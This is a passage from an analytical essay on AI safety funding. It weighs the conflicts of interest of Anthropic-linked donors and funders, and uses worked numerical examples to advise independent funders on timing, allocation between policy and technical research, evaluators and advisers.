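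Coefficient Giving could also come to depend on Anthropic through the donors it advises. Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, called it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expected it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. An adviser that hopes to attract Anthropic staff as donors has a reason not to offend them, even if it owns no shares in the company. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the companies' own value.

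Stan's argument fits the future better than the past, because most of Coefficient Giving's money so far came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. There is also some evidence that the prospect of new clients hasn't made Coefficient Giving timid, since it is funding the expansion of Redwood, which has repeatedly disputed Anthropic's public claims.

### Friends, relatives and former colleagues

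Two people who shaped the largest funder's views on AI now work at Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the company in early 2025 and led the revision of its safety policy. Carlsmith joined in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

A former colleague at Anthropic may be able to tell a grantmaker whether a research question is still worth asking or whether an applicant's last project was any good. But when an expert leaves a funder for a company, the funder loses a full-time adviser, and a confidentiality agreement limits what the expert can still share. Karnofsky and Carlsmith can probably tell their former colleagues less about Anthropic than they could once tell them about AI in general.

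The contacts also make it harder to know when two opinions are independent. According to Carlsmith, Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* summarised and developed much of his team's research. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving and a donor at Anthropic may both have learned about AI risk from these essays. If the essays contain a mistake, both may repeat it, and their agreement would make the mistake look more credible. In the earlier invented example with a small insider bias, adding an independent funder's money stopped helping once the correlation between the two donors' errors reached 0.5.

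Transformer warned of this kind of groupthink between employees of Anthropic and the nonprofits that monitor companies like it. It also reported that Leif Wenar and others think advisers such as Coefficient Giving are less well informed than they believe, and that other people disagree.

The two groups remain separate, however. Moskovitz wants Anthropic to slow down, and Nolan described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. The split shows only that their views differ on some questions. They could still share older assumptions, such as which technical problems matter most.

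These ties probably improve technical grants more than policy grants. If a contact says that a safety method has stopped working, other researchers can test that claim. A shared belief that careful companies should keep building advanced AI is much harder to test, and it affects how a funder divides money between research and campaigns for a pause.

### Smaller funders with different structures

Longview Philanthropy appears on course to direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, almost six times as much as in 2025. Most of this is its clients' money, so a grant's independence depends on the client's ties to AI companies, whichever adviser chose it. A grant from an Anthropic engineer, for example, would not count as independent. One of Longview's funds looks for projects whose value a wide range of donors can understand, so it may pass over unusual or politically sensitive ones.

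The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Its temporary evaluators each estimate how much more good every applicant would do with each additional sum of money. Software combines their estimates, and the funder decides how much influence each evaluator has. A single enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get money for a project that the others would ignore. This method makes individual grants less directly tied to Tallinn's financial interests, but the fund isn't independent while its main donor has a stake in Anthropic.

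The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects. It gave about $3 million in 2025, and a reorganisation may be delaying its decisions. The fund takes donations from the public and could count as independent, but only if its managers have no financial ties to AI companies and it doesn't rely on gifts from those companies' staff. The same conditions apply to AISTOF. Schmidt Sciences, another funder of AI safety research, doesn't qualify as independent because the fortune behind it comes from Google.

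No large current funder clearly meets the definition of an independent funder. Individual donors and small funds probably hold most of the independent money. AI-enriched donors therefore differ from current funders mainly in having stronger ties to AI companies and different kinds of knowledge.

### How the groups compare

Founders and company funds are harder to judge than current funders because they have made few known AI safety grants. The OpenAI Foundation gave some indication of its approach when it chose OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its AI resilience work. He knows the technology very well, but he is judging risks from a company he helped to build.

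In the table, "thin" marks a judgement based on little public evidence.

| | Current funders | Staff donors | Founders | Company funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the technology | Good, but slow to expect rapid progress; early knowledge mostly second-hand | Excellent in their own area; few see the whole company | Probably the best access to early knowledge; mixed record on forecasts | Could use the company's knowledge; thin |
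| Knowledge of recipients | Best of the four, especially for groups they already fund | Know some researchers, but few have experience of choosing grants | Little time to investigate; thin | Few known grants; thin |
| Knowledge of policy | Good and growing, but law and politics limit its use | Usually limited, except among policy staff; thin | Good access to officials; little known about their skill as donors; thin | Could use the company's policy staff; thin |
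| Freedom from bias | Mixed: some donors invested in Anthropic, and many people have friends there | Mixed: large stakes and loyalty, but some oppose their leaders | Probably low: by far the largest personal stakes; thin on actual grants | Probably low: close ties to the company and no announced purpose that would slow it down; thin on actual grants |

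## What should independent funders do now?

Independent funders can give now, save their money or leave AI safety to the new donors. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) argues for giving sooner based on how much money is coming, so his argument would hold even if the new donors had no special knowledge. He supposes that other people will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he has $200,000 to give. If he splits his money evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's funding but would add only 1% to next year's.

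In a reply to readers, Kaufman wrote that he was mainly thinking about how much projects benefit from smoother funding. Organisations take time to grow, so a gift that pays for a second team leader today may help a charity use a much larger gift well next year. When he wrote, the most likely time for Anthropic's listing was around June 2027, according to a prediction market, and he used a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier at five times that value, which strengthens his case. Kaufman reported in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that his household had drawn on its savings to give away 81% of its 2025 income.

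By his figures, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes grants much better. Suppose each doubling of the charity's budget does the same amount of good. The $100,000 then does almost nine times as much good this year as next. If the value of extra money falls more slowly, so that quadrupling the budget doubles the good, the $100,000 still does about three times as much this year. To break even, a funder who waits would have to spend the money about three to nine times as well next year. In the earlier invented example, two years of learning and a better-informed donor raised the number of good grants from 40 per 100 to 60, only 1.5 times as many.

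Kaufman's argument is much weaker for work that the new donors won't fund. If a pause group can expect $1 million this year and $1 million next year, a dollar is worth about the same to it in either year, so a funder needs some other reason to hurry, such as an approaching vote in Congress. A reader of Kaufman's post noted that the listing probably wouldn't help people who favour a pause, but might bring a lot of money to research on how AI models work internally. An independent funder can therefore prepare organisations for the new money or pay for work that the new donors won't fund. The choice depends on how far it trusts the new donors' priorities.

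### What the new donors' choices reveal

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-enriched donors will give $900 million to AI safety, with 25% going to policy work and the rest to technical research. An independent funder has $100 million and thinks policy work should get 40% of the combined $1 billion, or $400 million. The new donors will give policy work $225 million. Adding the funder's whole budget would raise that to only $325 million, so a funder with this view should spend everything on policy.

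But the new donors' choice of 25% is also evidence about the right share. In the earlier model of error and bias, an independent funder's estimate typically missed by 20 points and an insider's by 10, leaving bias aside. If the errors are unrelated, the best way to combine the two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. The weights are 1/400 for the funder and 1/100 for the new donors, so the new donors' view counts four times as much:

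(1 × 40% + 4 × 25%) / 5 = 28%

Policy work should then get $280 million. The funder should provide the missing $55 million and spend its other $45 million on technical research.

If the new donors are biased 10 points against policy work, their estimate would have been 35% without the bias. The combined estimate is then 36%, which leaves policy work $135 million short, so the funder should again give it the whole $100 million. The table shows other possibilities.

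| What the funder believes about the new donors | Best share for policy work | The funder's own spending on policy work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their view is worthless as evidence | 40% | $100 million |
| They are unbiased | 28% | $55 million |
| They lean 10 points against policy work | 36% | $100 million |
| They lean 10 points toward policy work | 20% | Nothing |
| They may lean about 10 points either way | 30% | $75 million |
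| They are unbiased, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the funder's | 25% | $25 million |

So the choice depends on whether the disagreement comes from the new donors' knowledge or their bias. Each point of bias against policy work adds $8 million to what the funder should spend on it, and a bias of about 6 points is enough to justify spending the whole budget there. If the funder and the new donors learned about AI from the same essays and advisers, the funder's own view may add nothing, as in the table's last row.

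The typical errors also depend on the question. An engineer may well be twice as accurate as an outsider about which safety methods will work, but she learns little from her job about whether a campaign can get a law passed. If the funder's typical error about policy were 10 points and the donors' were 20, the combined estimate would be 37% even if the donors had no bias, and all $100 million should go to policy.

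The new donors' donations may also be a poor guide to their opinions. Anthropic's match and the tax deduction make gifts to charities far more attractive to staff than gifts to advocacy groups. An employee who thinks advocacy does three times as much good per dollar might still give everything to charities. A funder should therefore ask staff what they think the field needs instead of inferring it from their donations.

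For a small donor, only the direction of the disagreement matters. Someone with $100,000 can't close a gap of tens of millions, so she should give it all to policy work if the combined estimate is above the 25% that the new donors will provide, and to technical research if it is below. With the typical errors of 20 and 10 points, the new donors would have to lean almost 4 points toward policy work before she should switch. Since individuals and small funds probably hold most of the independent money, many donors can skip the finer calculation.

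A large funder also faces the risk that the $900 million won't arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he expects AI donors to act more urgently. Suppose the funder puts all $100 million into policy work and the new donors then give only $300 million, split in the same proportions. Policy work would get about 44% of the total, more than the funder wanted. Giving in stages would reduce this risk.

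The new donors may also adjust their giving in response to the funder's. If they want policy work to get 25% of the full $1 billion and see that the funder has already provided $100 million, they will give $150 million instead of $225 million. Policy work then gets $250 million however the funder divides its money. The funder can avoid this by choosing projects that the new donors wouldn't have supported, since they would have no planned gifts to reduce.

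### Work the new donors will avoid or can't easily fund

Such projects include campaigns for a pause, groups that defend state AI laws against Anthropic's draft federal bill, and much of what advocacy groups do. Independent individuals have an advantage in funding advocacy groups because they have no company match to lose. If an independent donor saves 40% in tax by giving to a charity, an advocacy group would have to do about 1.7 times as much good per dollar to be equally attractive. For a longer-serving Anthropic employee, it would have to do almost seven times as much. Private foundations don't have this advantage because they can't freely pay for lobbying.

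Some of these groups want more donors. A forum post, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, lists the Secure AI Project as seeking money for 2026 and 2027. The group especially welcomes individual gifts of any size because they show broad support. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was also looking for money.

However, a group may be short of money because several careful funders have found it ineffective. The new donors' probable absence makes a good advocacy group more valuable to fund, but it doesn't make a bad group any better. A commenter on the same list found it hard to tell which groups most needed money or were best at advocacy. An independent funder should therefore ask earlier funders why they declined, and consider whether it would support the group if the new donors didn't exist.

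Independent funders could also announce their own gifts and favour groups that publish the names of their large donors. Voters and officials can't credit a campaign with independent support if they don't know who paid for it. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors behind it.

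### Are grants that need outside money 2 to 5 times as good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Marginal grants are the weakest ones that Good Ventures still thinks worth making.

Coefficient Giving gave four reasons why outside grants would be better than Good Ventures' marginal grants. Good Ventures declines some excellent grants, which other funders can make. Many policy groups need funders who suit their politics or country. New funders can make bets that Coefficient Giving has missed. The field also has too little money for the size of the risks, but this makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable too, so it can't explain why outside grants would be better.

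The second reason comes with a kind of matching. Many of Coefficient Giving's top recipients want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their budget, so each outside dollar may let them accept about one more dollar from it. But this is worth less than it seems, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar elsewhere. Suppose a recipient does *v* times as much good per dollar as a marginal grant. The outside dollar does *v* units of good, and the matching dollar adds *v* − 1, since it would have done 1 unit anyway:

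total gain = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. A grant to the recipient has to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as a marginal grant to reach the estimated range of 2 to 5. That is plausible for a strong policy group that Good Ventures can't fully fund, but the match alone can't produce that advantage.

Coefficient Giving published no calculation behind the estimate, which appeared in an appeal for new donors. Even so, the reasoning makes sense, and it seems to have remained valid for a while. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in 2026, wrote that money from other funders was scarcer than Coefficient Giving's own and that recipients were looking for more of it.

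The new donors will probably reduce the advantage of outside money, but more for some recipients than for others. An alignment research group that wants to rely less on Good Ventures can accept gifts from Anthropic staff, but an evaluator that refuses money from AI company staff can't, and a conservative policy group may not want to. An independent funder should therefore expect the estimate to hold longest for recipients who need money with no ties to AI companies.

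A funder can use Coefficient Giving's recommendations to find such grants quickly. It would then supply independent money but rely on the same grantmakers as everyone else. It could get some independent judgement by asking which proposals Coefficient Giving turned down and why, and investigating a few of them itself.

### Evaluators and critics who refuse company money

Funding independent evaluators helps every later donor, because donors of all kinds use the evaluators' findings. Evaluators that refuse staff money need someone to replace it. In the earlier example of two evaluators with budgets of $10 million a year, independent funders could spend about $35 million over three years to help the one without staff money keep pace with the other. That is a lot for small donors, but about a third of the $100 million budget in the allocation example.

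The evaluator could then come to depend on its new funders. By the third year, their money would make up about 60% of its budget, and it might hesitate to publish findings they disliked. Funders who worry about AI could push an evaluator toward alarm, just as company staff could push it toward reassurance. The evaluator would be safer with several funders who each promise money for three years and have no right to withdraw it over a finding than with one that renews its grant each year.

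Even with new money, evaluators would still depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. To spread the risk of losing that access, an independent funder could support some work that doesn't need the companies' permission, such as tests on released models, investigative journalism and comparisons of companies' safety promises with their conduct. Muehlhauser's list of projects that nobody was adequately running in 2026 includes a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors. A scorecard that rates Anthropic would be easier to trust if its funders had never owned Anthropic shares.

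Independent testing is the option that depends least on settling the disagreement with the new donors. If staff are right to favour technical research, the tests will help them find out which methods work, and if they are biased, the tests may reveal it.

### Advisers without company ties

An independent funder could also pay for advice for the new donors. Fortune (2026) describes some newly rich people who give to the first credible organisation with a compelling pitch, and others who turn back to their work and miss the chance to give. It predicts that most will choose a donor-advised fund and put off deciding where to give. Most Anthropic staff can't move their shares until spring 2027, so an adviser who starts this winter would have a few months to learn about possible recipients before then.

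A good adviser could influence far more money than she costs. Muehlhauser expected each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If an independent funder pays an adviser $300,000 a year and she influences $30 million, she only has to make that money do 1% more good to justify her cost, assuming it would otherwise do as much good per dollar as the funder's own grants. She would also have less reason to tell her clients what they want to hear, because they wouldn't be paying her salary.

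Advisers without ties to the field may know less about it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, acknowledges in the summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and says that these ties can provide useful context. A rule against every friendship in a small field would exclude most of the people who can judge its researchers. A narrower rule could forbid advisers to own AI company shares, work for an AI company or apply for a job at one, and require them to disclose friendships. These advisers would still know people in the field, but would have less to gain from pleasing a company.

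The new donors may also ignore an adviser they didn't choose, particularly if the adviser's funder is known for criticising their employer. An independent funder could test demand by paying one or two advisers for a year before building an organisation. If few donors consulted them, the advisers could still investigate grants for the funder.

### Publishing the reasons for grants

Even donors who don't want an adviser may read about earlier grants. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, published its reasons for a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank. The grant pays for polling and communications to defend the UK's position on AI safety. Founders Pledge argued that rebuilding the UK's safety institutions would cost far more than defending them now. A later donor can check whether the polling took place and whether the institutions survived,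 and reconsider the argument if not.

Lists of recommendations are more informative when they explain how the entries were chosen. Coefficient Giving (2025) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors in December 2025, but warned that it had included many because they suited individuals, and that the list wasn't a guide to its strongest recipients. A donor who skipped the warning could easily mistake the list for such a guide.

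The most useful records would include what the funder expected to happen, how likely it thought success was and which alternatives it rejected. Without a record of rejections, a new donor who sees an unfunded project can't tell whether other funders disliked it or never considered it. Writing this down takes grantmakers' time, though, and some of the most important reasons concern individuals and can't be published, such as that an applicant screamed at his staff. A funder could publish its view of the plan and discuss the people privately with donors who are considering a grant.

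Published reasoning can also spread mistakes. If ten new donors copy one funder's judgement, their money adds no independent check on it. The funder can reduce this risk by setting out its evidence separately from its conclusion, so that readers can disagree. It could also ask a new donor to write down her own view before reading the funder's, which takes little time and lets both of them see where they differ.

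### Consulting company staff while keeping the decision

An independent funder can use some of what company staff know without letting them choose its grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with nonprofits. The corporation helps arrange the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and can refuse to handle one whose risks seem too great. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. The panel includes the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, and five of its members are anonymous by choice.

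The panel cannot approve or veto grants, but the corporation at first mistakenly told some of the fund's evaluators that the panel could. Any funder who consults company staff should state the staff's role in writing at the start, because they may argue differently if they think they have a veto. The corporation usually tells the evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but keeps each organisation's answers private so that members can speak freely. This privacy would matter even more to an engineer whose opinion might annoy her employer.

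Company staff would be most useful on narrow technical questions. A funder could give several engineers five proposals for research on monitoring AI systems and ask each engineer to rank them independently. Their rankings would draw on what they know without revealing confidential results. The funder could also ask each engineer for the best argument against her first choice, since a similar exercise greatly reduced self-serving bias in Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments. It should not ask them how much to spend on campaigns for a pause, because they know less about that question and have a larger stake in the answer.

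Dessein found that delegating can work better than asking for advice, which is a reason for funders to do more than consult people from AI companies. For a purely technical choice, a funder might do well to give a small budget to a trusted former employee who has sold her shares, since her bias is probably small. A funder who can't estimate an adviser's bias has more reason to keep control, especially over how it divides money between research and policy.

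### When waiting is the better choice

Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, makes the most ambitious case for waiting, which has little to do with the new donors. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill and Davidson, who study how society should prepare for advanced AI, argued that investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times before philanthropists spend the money, and that AI workers would by then let charities expand without the difficulty of hiring people. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might spend only 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding projects,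 thought 30 to 50% was better.

Manifund's main reply is that the future donors' wealth is already invested in AI and will grow too. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding or wait until the money has grown tenfold. But the new donors' $100 billion a year would also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion would be about 1% of the total. Pollard reported a lower estimate from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. With her figure, the donor's share would still fall from half to less than 3%. Money for causes that the new donors ignore would be diluted much less.

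An independent funder also can't follow MacAskill's plan and stay independent, because the high returns come from investing in AI. If it buys AI companies' shares and waits, it will have the same kind of financial stake as the donors whose judgement it hoped to balance. It can hold government bonds instead, but it would give up the returns that made waiting attractive.

How quickly to spend also depends on when money will stop making a difference. The forum post *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* considers a donor who wants to give equal amounts every year until AI makes their money irrelevant, at an unknown date. In a related calculation, if each doubling of a year's spending does the same amount of good and there is a 20% chance each year that money stops mattering, the best plan is to spend 20% of what is left every year. After three years the donor has spent 49%, near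 the top of Manifund's range. MacAskill and Davidson would reject the assumption, because they expect money to do the most good during the intelligence explosion. But they agree that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and MacAskill worries that philanthropy may need real-world practice that AI can't speed up.

That worry applies to any plan to wait for better information. Funders learn partly by making grants and seeing what happens, so if many of them stop, everyone will know less in two years than they otherwise would. Manifund adds that grants made now create organisations that later donors can support.

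Waiting for a particular fact is easier to justify. A funder should wait if the decision depends on a technical fact that will soon be public, the delay would do little harm and the funder keeps control of the money. Suppose it must choose between two methods of monitoring AI systems, and only one will work on the next generation of models. Today it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. In three months, after a company publishes its test results, it would have an 80% chance. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces the project's value by more than 37.5%. A three-month delay is unlikely to reduce the value of a two-year research project that much, but it could make a grant to a campaign worthless if Congress votes next month.

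The wait should usually be short. In the earlier comparison, Anthropic staff knew things at most about 12 weeks before the public did, so a funder can often get that kind of fact by waiting that long. If a company is unlikely ever to publish the fact, the funder should consult someone who has seen the evidence or choose a project that would be useful whatever the fact turns out to be.

The funder must keep control of its money because better information is useful only to whoever makes the decision. If it spends the money on another cause and expects the new donors to take over, it can't respond when the test results come out. Keeping control is also risky, since people's values can change while they save. Forethought suggested handing the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed purpose, but for a three-month delay, a written decision date would be enough. The funder could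 also pay the research team's salaries while it waits, so that the team's members don't take other jobs.
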